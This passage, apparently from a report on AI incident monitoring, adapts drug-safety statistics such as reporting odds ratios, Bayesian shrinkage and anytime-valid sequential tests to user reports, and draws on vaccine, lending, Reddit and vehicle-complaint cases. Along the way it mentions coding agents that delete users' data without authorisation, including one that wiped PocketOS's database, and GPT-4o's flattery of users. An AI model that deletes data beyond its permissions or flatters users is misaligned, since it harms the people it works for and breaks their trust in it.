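Deletion makes up six times as large a share of the reports about Model X as of the reports about other models. The reporting odds ratio does the same with odds, dividing deletion reports by all other reports in each row:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 19,900) ≈ 6.2

The two are close whenever the failure makes up a small share of reports. A confidence interval for the odds ratio is simple to calculate. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), here about 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 4.1 to 9.3. The 30 reports about Model X account for three-quarters of the variance, so collecting more reports about other models would hardly narrow the interval.

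Analysts set thresholds for what counts as a signal, a pattern that deserves investigation. *Comparative real-world safety profiles of caspofungin, micafungin, and anidulafungin*, a study of three antifungal drugs, uses two common thresholds, both of which require at least three reports. For the odds ratio, the lower end of the 95% interval must also be above 1. For the proportional ratio, the ratio must also be at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) at least 4. Model X easily meets both thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 97.

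These ratios cancel out some of the unknowns that make raw counts hard to interpret. If the number of Model X users doubles, all its reports should double and the 3% share stays the same. If people become twice as willing to report everything, all four numbers double and the ratio is still 6.

But a high ratio does not necessarily mean a high failure rate. Suppose Model X and Model Y have the same number of users, delete data equally often, and each have 30 deletion reports. Model X has 1,000 reports in all, while Model Y has 3,000 because users also complain a lot about its manners. Deletion makes up 3% of the reports about Model X and only 1% of those about Model Y, so Model X looks worse because people have fewer other complaints about it.

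The ratio also depends on which models are compared. If most people use Model X as a coding agent and most other models in the database are chatbots with no access to files, Model X will have more deletion reports. An analyst should compare it with other coding agents. If deletion makes up 3% of their reports as well, the ratio is 1 and the problem is common to coding agents in general. That might be the more important finding, but a ratio calculated only among coding agents would not flag it.

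### How publicity can hide a signal

Now suppose a news story about another company's agent prompts 1,000 people to report deletions by models other than Model X, while nothing about Model X changes.

| | Deletion reports | All other reports | Total | Deletion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other models | 1,100 | 19,900 | 21,000 | 5.2% |

The proportional ratio falls from 6 to about 0.57, and the odds ratio to about 0.56. Model X now appears to delete less data than its rivals. Drug-safety analysts call this masking. Reports about one product raise the background rate that analysts use to judge all the others, which hides a real signal. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage, regulators' actions and competition from other drugs among the influences that distort these comparisons.

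Publicity can also create a signal. If the news story had been about Model X and prompted 100 extra deletion reports about it, the ratio would have risen from 6 to nearly 24, with no change in how often the model deleted anything.

An analyst who knows about the news story can leave out the product it concerned, or compare only the reports filed before the story appeared. In the example, either step would bring the ratio back to about 6, provided the extra reports all concerned that one product. Masking is more dangerous when nobody knows which reports were prompted by publicity. The safest rule is to treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, but never to treat a low one as evidence that a product is safe. Reading the 30 reports about Model X avoids the masking problem, because the news story does not change what is in them.

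### Why Bayesian methods distrust small numbers

Ratios are unreliable when reports are few. Suppose a newly released model has only ten reports, one of them about deletion. Deletion's share is 10%, which gives a proportional ratio of 20, more than three times Model X's. The usual formula gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 2.8 to 176, so even the lower end is above 1. Only the rule requiring three reports prevents this single report from triggering an alarm. An analyst who screens 10,000 unrelated pairs of products and failures can expect up to about 250 to pass the interval test by chance.

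Bayesian methods start from the assumption that most products have no special connection with most failures, so that a typical ratio is close to 1. They move away from 1 only as far as the evidence justifies. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. For the new model, the expected number is 0.5% of ten reports, or 0.05:

(1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 2.7

For Model X, the expected number is 0.5% of 1,000 reports, or 5:

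(30 + 0.5) ÷ (5 + 0.5) ≈ 5.5

The new model's ratio shrinks from 20 to 2.7, while Model X's shrinks only from 6 to 5.5. Model X now ranks first, which is sensible because its ratio is based on 30 reports. The information component, a widely used Bayesian measure, is the logarithm of a similar ratio.

*Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, a study of two allergy drugs, notes that Bayesian methods reduce false positives but may delay a signal. The delay can be short when the background rate is low. Researchers later ran a Bayesian screen on the old VAERS data, and it flagged RotaShield in February 1999, when the system had only four reports of intussusception. That was three months before the 19-state investigation began and five months before the pause, and the screen did not require data on how many doses doctors had given. Because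 the researchers tested the screen in hindsight on a side effect they already knew to be real, the result does not show how many harmless vaccines it would also have flagged.

### How often the methods are right

Researchers test these methods on reference sets, which are lists of drug-event pairs. In some pairs the event is a known side effect of the drug, and in others it is believed to be unrelated. Sensitivity is the share of known side effects that a method flags. Positive predictive value is the share of the method's flags that are correct.

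*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* compared the reporting odds ratio with a method based on how soon people fell ill after taking a drug. The odds ratio's sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, against 0.08 to 0.34 for the timing method. Both had a positive predictive value between 0.93 and 1.00, so at most 7% of alarms were false. In the largest group of drug-event pairs, the odds ratio had a sensitivity of 0.60 and correctly flagged 1,732 side effects. The published rates imply that it missed roughly 1,150 others and raised about 130 false alarms. Its sensitivity rose to 0.74 among pairs with more reports.

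The share of false alarms may not stay as low in everyday screening, because it depends on how many of the pairs are real side effects. If half the pairs in a reference set are real, a method with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a positive predictive value of 0.93 flags about 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. If only one pair in 100 is real, about 88% of the same method's alarms will be false. The method can still be worth using if checking an alarm takes an afternoon and missing a side effect leads to deaths, but it requires people to check the alarms.

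The analyst's choices also affect the result. *Exploring the complexities* cites a comparison of several methods across national, international and company databases. None was consistently best, and gains in sensitivity often came with more false alarms. Precision also fell over a drug's life, as unrelated reports accumulated. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) analysed 399 true and false drug-event pairs in many different ways, on the hypothesis that a signal is more likely to be real if it varies less from one analysis to the next. The antifungal study took a simpler precaution and counted a signal only when three different methods agreed.

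### How much goes unreported

Measuring under-reporting requires a second, independent list of cases. If researchers find 100 cases in hospital records and 47 of them are also in VAERS, then VAERS probably contains about 47% of all cases, including those on neither list. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture.

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched VAERS reports about RotaShield with cases from two studies, using birth date, sex, state and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. It estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of the cases that occurred in 19 states between December 1998 and June 1999.

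That figure probably overstates how well VAERS picked up cases before the publicity. The three sources together had 84 cases, and 47% of those is about 39, but VAERS had only 15 reports at the time of the July announcement. Many of the reports must have arrived later, after doctors had learned from the publicity what to look for. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases before the October withdrawal. Few infants would have received the vaccine after July, and the raised risk lasted only a couple of weeks after a dose, so most of those cases had probably happened before the pause. The publicity mainly brought out real cases that doctors had not reported.

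Under-reporting of ordinary drug reactions is worse. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Reporting also changes over time. The number of Yellow Cards from UK health professionals doubled between 2009 and 2017, then fell significantly among GPs, pharmacists and hospital doctors in 2018, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card*. The agency asked doctors to report more and did not conclude that medicines had become safer.

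Even severe under-reporting leaves a disproportionality ratio unchanged if it affects every kind of report equally. If people had reported a tenth as much in the Model X example, there would be three deletion reports out of 100 for Model X and ten out of 2,000 for the others, and the ratio would still be 6. But the interval around the odds ratio would widen from 4.1–9.3 to about 1.7–23, and one report fewer would put Model X below the three-report minimum. Under-reporting is also uneven in practice. People are more likely to report a failure that is sudden, obvious and easy to blame on the product, and a ratio cannot correct for the under-reporting of other failures.

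### What patients notice

For its first four decades, the Yellow Card scheme took reports from health professionals but not from patients. Professionals are usually better able to judge whether a drug caused a symptom, but they learn of many side effects only if the patient mentions them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned work on reporting systems for patients because it thought these systems could reveal important information that health professionals do not report.

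*Evaluation of Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to the UK Yellow Card Scheme* (Avery et al., 2011) compared patients' and professionals' reports from the scheme's early years of patient reporting. Patients tended to report different drugs and reactions than professionals did, and they described in more detail how a reaction affected their lives. Their reports also produced possible signals that professionals' reports alone did not. Possible signals still have to be investigated, so the study is better evidence that patients widen the search for side effects than that they find more true ones.

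The MHRA describes a pregnant woman, Liz, who noticed unusual effects after taking a blood pressure medicine and filed a Yellow Card. Her report helped identify a previously unrecognised side effect. Someone had to read it, because no ratio could have picked out a single report like hers.

For AI, this supports collecting accounts from ordinary users as well as experts, even if many users misjudge the cause. A programmer can identify the command that deleted a database, but only the person using a companion chatbot, or someone close to them, is likely to notice that the user has stopped sleeping.

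### What AI reporting lacks

RotaShield reports were easy to group because every doctor used the same name for the same condition, and an X-ray could confirm it. Drug-safety databases use MedDRA, a medical dictionary that gives each kind of event a standard name, called a preferred term. No equivalent dictionary is in general use for AI failures. One user may write that an agent "wiped" a folder, another that it lost their work, and a third that a rollback failed. If a clerk filed half of Model X's 30 deletion reports under "data loss" but coded the other models' reports correctly, the ratio would drop from 6 to 3.

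*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an AI reporting system start with a narrow, clearly defined set of severe events, which core developers would have to report. Reports of lesser harms would be voluntary. Narrow definitions would make the counts comparable. But the first report of a new failure mode will often fit no existing category, so somebody should also read the reports filed under "other".

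The product is also harder to identify in reports about AI. RotaShield was one vaccine with one manufacturer throughout its nine months in use. An AI developer may change a model several times in that period, or change its instructions and tools while keeping its name. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database combined Cursor's software with Anthropic's model and used a delete function provided by Railway, so a report of the deletion could be counted under any of the three products.

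Grouping versions together can hide a fault. Suppose all 30 of Model X's deletion reports came after an update, as did 170 reports about other matters. The updated version has a deletion share of 15% and a ratio of 30, but across all versions the ratio is only 6. Splitting the data by version reveals the change but leaves fewer reports for each version, so a Bayesian method will be slower to raise an alarm. Reports would be much more useful if the product automatically attached the exact version and the list of enabled tools, since few users know either.

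The most serious gap is in confirming signals. Kaiser's researchers could count vaccinated and unvaccinated infants, and analysts can now use CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink to test for excess cases as health records come in. Gailmard and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to track AI's real-world use and its consequences. To check the signal about Model X, investigators would need to know how many sessions gave it permission to delete files, how many of those ended in an unauthorised deletion, and the same figures for comparable agents. Each developer has at most its own part of that information.

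In one respect, AI developers have an easier task than CDC did. If they have kept the model version and have the user's permission to examine the session, they can run the same task a thousand times in a sealed test environment and count the deletions. This works for a coding agent, but much less well for a chatbot that may have harmed someone over months of conversation. Investigating that kind of harm would require following users and comparing them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

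## A statistical test that runs as reports arrive

The ratios that drug regulators calculate describe a database on the day someone analyses it. But reports keep arriving, and an analyst who wants an early warning needs to check them every day. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that allows daily checks. It searches a stream of individual reports for groups of people who are disproportionately harmed by a system, such as a vaccine or a lender's algorithm.

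### Why checking every day causes false alarms

A significance test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. Running it again after each new batch of reports raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 19% after ten equal batches and 37% after 100. An analyst who never stops checking will eventually get one. Waiting for 1,000 reports and testing once would avoid the problem, but the harm might have been obvious after 100 reports.

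A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the analyst can stop at any point and for any reason.

The version that Dai and colleagues found most useful works like gambling. The analyst starts with 1 unit of money and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The more the money grows, the stronger the evidence that the group is over-represented. If the group is not over-represented, the bets are fair at best, and by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the money has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An analyst who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the database.

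### The hypothesis and the algorithm

For each group, the null hypothesis is that the group is not over-represented by more than a chosen factor, β:

group's share of reports ≤ β × group's share of users

With β = 1, any over-representation counts against the hypothesis. With β = 2, only a share of reports more than double the share of users does. The test then runs as follows:

1. The analyst lists the groups, finds each one's share of users, and chooses β and an acceptable overall risk of a false alarm, α.
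2. When a report arrives, the algorithm updates the evidence for every group. It multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(1 − β × share of users) if the reporter belongs to the group, and by 1 − λ × β × share of users if not.
3. The algorithm flags any group whose evidence reaches the number of groups divided by α.

The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it as data accumulate on how often the group reports. Groups can overlap, so a report from a 25-year-old woman can count towards women, people under 30, and women under 30.

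The threshold in the third step includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the groups. An analyst who tested 100 groups with a 5% risk each could expect about five false alarms. Giving each group a risk of 0.05% keeps the total risk at 5% and raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a group makes up 10% of an AI product's users but sends 20% of the reports, and the analyst sets β = 1. The best bet multiplies the evidence by 2 (20% ÷ 10%) for each report from the group, and by 8/9 (80% ÷ 90%) for each other report. If the group sent 10% of the reports, the average multiplier would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet would be fair.

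After 70 reports, 14 of them from the group, the evidence is 2¹⁴ × (8/9)⁵⁶ ≈ 22, enough for an alarm. If only seven had come from the group, it would be about 0.08. The average time to an alarm follows from the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence:

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.0444 per report

Reaching 20 takes about ln 20 ÷ 0.0444, or 68 reports, and reaching 2,000 takes about 171. The true averages are a little higher, because the final report usually carries the evidence past the threshold. The best λ here is 10/9, slightly above the permitted maximum, but a λ of 1 takes almost exactly as long. A real analyst would not know in advance that the group sends 20% of reports, so the algorithm would need some extra time to find a good bet.

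| Over-representation tolerated | 1 group | 100 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | 68 reports | 171 reports | 275 reports |
| 50% (β = 1.5) | 332 reports | 841 reports | 1,351 reports |
| 100% (β = 2) | No alarm expected | No alarm expected | No alarm expected |

Testing more groups requires only a few more reports, because the evidence grows by multiplication as reports arrive. Tolerating some over-representation requires many more, about five times as many if the analyst suspects that the group may simply complain 50% more than average.

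### Young men and heart inflammation

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on a harm that doctors already knew about. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers replayed the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine in the order they arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 overlapping groups and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from CDC data. They set α at 10% and β at 2, assuming that no group makes false reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate.

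The researchers compared the betting test with two others, one cautious and one quick, that count a group's reports and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the tolerated number by a wide enough margin. The cautious test controls false alarms however few reports there are. The quick test controls them only approximately, so the researchers did not let it raise an alarm before the 25th report.

| Test | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Males aged 12–17 flagged |
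|---|---|---|
| Betting | After 61 reports (23 March 2021) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| Cautious count | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 530 reports (30 May) |
| Quick count | After 34 reports (22 February) | After 256 reports (10 May) |

The younger group came later partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Chance also affected the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm by the 100th report in about 80 of the shuffles, and the cautious count did so in about 20.

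The studies confirming that young men were the worst-affected group came out later in 2021 and in 2022. One of them used VAERS reports up to August 2021, about five months more data than the betting test needed. The test would have had a much smaller lead over doctors' first suspicions, if any. Doctors had already begun publishing individual cases, and Dai and colleagues suggest that an analyst would have looked at myocarditis because of those cases. Without that clue, an analyst might have had to test 1,000 symptoms in each of the 29 groups. The threshold would then rise from 290 to 290,000, roughly doubling the number of myocarditis reports needed.

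### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment used real loan decisions but simulated reports. In 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, of the news site The Markup, found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals that persisted after they took applicants' finances into account. Dai and colleagues used about 183,000 applications that three of the largest lenders had refused, and simulated which applicants would have complained. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning that their debts were low for their income.

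In one simulation, everyone who was refused complained. In a second, 90% of refused applicants with healthy ratios complained, but only 10% of those with the worst ratios did. A third reversed those percentages, so most complaints came from people the lender had better reason to refuse. With β = 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 519 reports in the first simulation, 638 in the second and 403 in the third. The groups it flagged first had suffered the harm at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate, even in the third simulation.

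The quick count was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and mostly poor complaints, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times the norm. Raising β also made all the tests much slower. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports on average, and in one simulation the cautious count never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports.

The Markup's analysis used data from all of 2019 and appeared more than a year after 2019 ended. If every refused applicant had complained, the betting test would have had its 519 reports by the second day of 2019. If one in 100 had complained, it would have taken about three and a half months. Both estimates assume that refusals were spread evenly over the year.

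The experiment's measure of harm is also questionable because it divides refusals of people with healthy ratios by all of a group's applicants, not just those with healthy ratios. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of healthy-ratio applicants from every group. If 60% of one group's applicants have healthy ratios and 40% of another's do, the first group's rate of harm is 6% and the second's is 4%, although the lender treated them identically. The paper gives the average risk of the flagged groups but does not name them, so readers cannot check whether they are the groups that The Markup identified.

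### When a group simply complains more

The test can show that a group is over-represented among reports, but to infer that the group suffers more harm, the analyst has to assume something about who reports. In the worked example, a group that suffers no extra harm but reports at twice the average rate would also send 20% of the reports. The alarm would sound just as soon, and collecting more reports would not reveal the mistake.

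Dai and colleagues deal with this by setting a limit on uneven reporting. Suppose the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average ratio. If the test flags the group at β, then:

group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

If b is 1.25 and the test flags a group at β = 1.75, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If b could be 2, the group might be safer than average even though the test flags it at the same β.

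A second formula gives a minimum for the actual rate of harm, but the analyst must know how often people file reports when they have had a real problem and when they have not. These rates are hard to know for rare failures. In the earlier example of a coding agent that fails 20 times per million uses, users reported 2% of failures. If there are no false reports, a group flagged at β = 1.5 must have at least 30 failures per million uses. But if users report only 0.2% of failures, the minimum is 300 per million for the same reports.

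The test also needs each group's share of users, which outsiders rarely know for an AI product. Developers know a user's country, subscription and model version, but often not their age or race. Different groups have also reported different problems at different rates in existing systems, according to research cited in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). For AI, reporting rates could easily differ more than twofold, because some users are much better placed than others to notice a failure. When the test compares kinds of people, an alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but weak evidence of unequal harm.

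AI users would come much closer to meeting the conditions if they were grouped by product version. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine in this way to find manufacturing faults. An AI developer that sends an update to a random 10% of users knows their share exactly and has little reason to expect them to complain more than the rest. If those users send 20% of the reports, the update is probably the cause, and the developer could know after about 68 reports. An outside organisation could run the same test if the developer published the share of users on each version and reporters could tell which version they had.

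Publicity would still distort the test, because the basic version treats reports as independent. If one user's post prompts ten others in the same group to report the same event, those ten reports multiply the evidence in the example by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The test would also miss a failure that affects everyone equally, since every group's share of reports would stay the same.

### A test on Reddit posts

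Comparing new reports with earlier ones makes it unnecessary to know who uses the product. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. They left out deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. Software sorted the posts by topic, and an anytime-valid test checked whether a topic had become more than 5% more common than before.

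Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In a replay of the posts in order, the test raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, about six months before an update to the model made its flattery of users a public controversy.

The alarm depended on how the software defined the topic. The test never raised an alarm with the definition the software had learned by March 2023, and it raised the October alarm only with a definition from April 2024. The researchers also chose to test therapy knowing that it had become important. The alarm signaled a change in use, not a failure. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life, and someone would have had to read the posts to learn whether anyone was in danger. The forum's users were also not typical, since Reddit's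 users tend to be young, male, white and educated.

### Reports as a way to evaluate AI

Dai and colleagues argue that aggregated individual reporting by the public should be a standard part of evaluating AI systems after release. Under their definition, people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The AI Incident Database does not meet this definition because it mostly collects news events involving many different systems.

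Dai and colleagues argue that users find problems developers did not think to test for, and that combining reports makes each one harder to dismiss as a fluke. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer them one by one. Academics had found worrying patterns in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from them. By contrast, a project called FairFare combined ride-share drivers' pay records, and its statistics helped drivers to organise and led to legislation.

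FairFare is better evidence for combining reports than for discovering unknown problems, because its organisers had decided in advance to measure pay. Another of the paper's examples, a Mozilla project, collected recommended YouTube videos that viewers regretted watching. It found that non-English speakers fared worst, but YouTube never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

Dai and colleagues also argue on democratic grounds that people who live with a consequential system should be able to object to it for as long as it operates, much as citizens can withdraw their consent from a government. That is a reason to give them a reporting channel even if it seldom beats the developer's own monitoring. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that too few people may use the channel, that some may try to manipulate it, and that a developer can ignore the results. An outside administrator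 has more freedom to publish but may run out of money.

### Sorting incidents into epidemic phases

Most public data on AI failures comes from news stories, which are too sparse and uneven for a test like the one above. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a coarser judgment, modelled on the way health agencies describe epidemics. They would assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

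- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls
- endemic (persistently common), without effective controls
- endemic, but under control
- rare, because controls work

Governments could then match their response to the phase, for example by monitoring a problem while it is rare and auditing companies when it expands. The researchers tested the scheme on 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles and 296 with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), all from the AI Incident Database. They tried to correct for late reporting, media attention and growth in use.

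California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, and these reports provided an independent check on the news-based data. Phases based on the news stories matched those based on the collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the news-based data rose because of the coverage.

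Deepfakes have no such check, and nobody knows how many people make them. As a substitute for that number, the researchers counted the stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake tools. Stars measure programmers' interest, and many people who make deepfakes never visit GitHub. The researchers found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, but the phase they assigned to it depended on which rules they used. The six-phase rules classified the period as endemic and under control, while a simpler set classified it as endemic without effective controls. Abraham and colleagues preferred the second label because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk structurally. A government choosing between new regulation and continued monitoring would need to know which label was right.

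The researchers concluded that statistics alone cannot assign the phases and that experts should assign them using the statistics. They showed how experts might use news reports to trace the arrival of Waymo and Cruise in California, but they had already analysed the collision data, so this was not a blind test. Mengesha and colleagues offer a simpler scheme with four categories, based on whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling, and a fifth label, "unclassifiable", for cases where the data cannot support a judgment. Deepfakes may fall under this label until someone can estimate how many people make them.

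## Driver and bystander reports about Tesla and Waymo vehicles

In the United States, anyone who sees a car behave dangerously can report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order a recall. NHTSA accepts complaints about driving software in the same way as complaints about brakes or airbags. A complaint doesn't have to involve a crash, so many describe near misses.

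### From a complaint to a recall

People can complain online, by phone or by post. The form asks for the vehicle, the date of the incident and an account of what happened, and NHTSA publishes the complaints without the complainants' names. Screeners in its Office of Defects Investigation read them alongside the figures on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must submit. A worrying pattern can then go through four stages:

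1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators ask the manufacturer for its own complaints, records and analysis.
2. In an engineering analysis, they test vehicles and collect more detailed data.
3. If they find a safety defect, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for a recall, and can order one if it refuses.
4. If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the repair works.

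Manufacturers often recall vehicles before the third stage, and the law requires them to act once they know of a safety defect. Anyone who thinks NHTSA has overlooked a defect can petition for an investigation, and the agency has 120 days to grant or refuse it.

### Complaints that nobody read properly

General Motors (GM) sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out and the airbags stopped working, just when the driver was most likely to need them. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first encountered the problem. Its compensation fund eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

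Drivers had been describing near misses all along. The New York Times found more than 260 complaints to NHTSA over 11 years, about two a month, that these cars had suddenly shut off while moving. NHTSA also had a Wisconsin state trooper's 2007 report on a fatal crash, which identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not opened. Its staff considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. They had not understood that a key in the wrong position could disable an airbag.

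*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, found that one employee did the first reading of all the complaints NHTSA received. There were about 78,000 in 2014, an average of 330 a day for that employee. Even with a full eight-hour day spent only on reading, that left less than 90 seconds for each complaint. About one in ten went on to a specialist. The audit also found that staff who interpreted statistical tests on manufacturers' data had no training in statistics.

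A complaint about a stalled engine looks trivial to a screener who spends 90 seconds on it, but much more serious to someone who knows that the same fault disables the airbags and has just read 20 similar complaints. NHTSA accepted the auditors' recommendations, but hiring more screeners would not have been enough without the engineering knowledge to connect the stalls with the airbags.

### How publicity multiplied complaints about Toyotas

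Complaints about Toyotas were a different problem for NHTSA because so many arrived at once. In August 2009, an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of their borrowed Lexus, a Toyota brand, and the car accelerated out of control. News programs repeatedly played a passenger's emergency call from the speeding car. Over the following months, Toyota recalled millions of cars, first for floor mats and then for pedals that could stick, and Congress held hearings.

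Complaints of unintended acceleration surged. In about three weeks in early 2010, NHTSA received reports of 13 more deaths, in crashes dating back as far as 2005. The number of deaths since 2000 that people blamed on the problem rose from 34 in February to 89 by late May. Few of the added deaths could have happened in those three months. Most of the increase was stimulated reporting, in which people reported older crashes after hearing the news.

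Congress wanted to know whether Toyota's electronic throttle was causing runaway cars, and NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to find out. They studied the circuits, analysed more than 280,000 lines of software and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to cause a runaway car, but that this did not prove none existed. NHTSA's own analysis concluded that publicity was the main reason for the timing and volume of the complaints. In more than half of the crashed cars whose data recorders it read, the driver had not braked at all, which suggests that many had pressed the wrong pedal.

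The complaints had some basis, since trapped and sticking pedals were real defects. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case over misleading the public about these defects. Courts also continued to hear claims about electronic faults. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a crash that killed one woman, after a software expert testified about flaws in the throttle's code. Investigators could infer very little from the surge in complaints about how common any of these causes was.

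### Dating the event, not the report

Counting complaints by incident date rather than arrival date is a simple way to reduce the effect of publicity. Suppose a fault occurs 100 times a month and people normally report 5 of those cases. After a news story in the seventh month, people report 20 of that month's cases and send late reports of 5 more from each of the previous six months. The seventh month then has 50 complaints by arrival date but 20 by incident date.

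| | Each of months 1–6 | Month 7 | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 100 | 100 | None |
| Reports, by date received | 5 | 50 | Tenfold |
| Reports, by date of failure | 10 | 20 | Twofold |

Dating reports by when the failure happened removes most of the false rise but not all of it, because people report recent events more readily than old ones. An analyst can also compare only the months before the story. In the example, each of those months has 10 reports. A steady rise could have meant that the fault was really spreading, although fading memories can produce a similar slope. The best check is a record made at the time for another purpose, such as a repair bill, an insurance claim or a video, because publicity can prompt people to look for old records but cannot create them. Publicity about one make can also mask a signal about another.

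### Teslas that brake for nothing

Tesla's driver-assistance software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Owners have complained for years that it sometimes brakes hard with nothing in the way, a problem they call phantom braking. A driver following closely may then hit the Tesla from behind.

On 2 February 2022 The Washington Post reported that NHTSA had received 107 such complaints in three months, or about 36 a month, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, or about 1.5 a month. The rise came before the article, but earlier discussion on owners' forums and specialist websites may have encouraged more people to complain. Tesla had also sold many more cars, and in May 2021 it had begun replacing radar with a camera-only system in its Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America. A real increase in the failure rate is plausible, but the complaint counts alone are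 not enough to distinguish it from growth in the number of cars.

Two weeks after the article, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It cited 354 complaints over nine months, none reporting a crash or an injury. By early May it had 758. The new complaints arrived at about 37 a week, four times the earlier average of nine. Complaints that readers filed in the two weeks after the article may also explain some of the difference between the newspaper's total and NHTSA's, but the two may have counted differently.

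| Period | Complaints | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months to autumn 2021 | 34 | 1.5 a month |
| Three months before the article | 107 | 36 a month |
| Nine months to mid-February 2022 (NHTSA's count) | 354 | 9 a week |
| Mid-February to early May 2022 (NHTSA's count) | 404 | 37 a week |

The rise in reports before the article was a good reason to investigate, but the later rise added little evidence about how often the braking happened. Each new report could still help engineers work out when it happens. Tesla had better records than anyone else, since its cars log what their software does. In 2021 it had recalled nearly 12,000 cars after confirming that one software version could trigger false emergency braking, and it fixed them with an update.

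In November 2022 a Tesla Model S changed lanes on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and braked to a stop, causing an eight-vehicle pile-up that injured nine people. Data Tesla sent to NHTSA showed that the car's driver-assistance software had been active within 30 seconds of the crash. Complaints about phantom braking had surged about a year earlier, but phantom braking may not have caused this crash. The Model S was not one of the models under investigation, and a sudden stop after a lane change may be a separate fault. By mid-2025, more than three years after opening its preliminary evaluation, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a finding from it.

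### Waymo cars and Austin's school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, close to children getting off.

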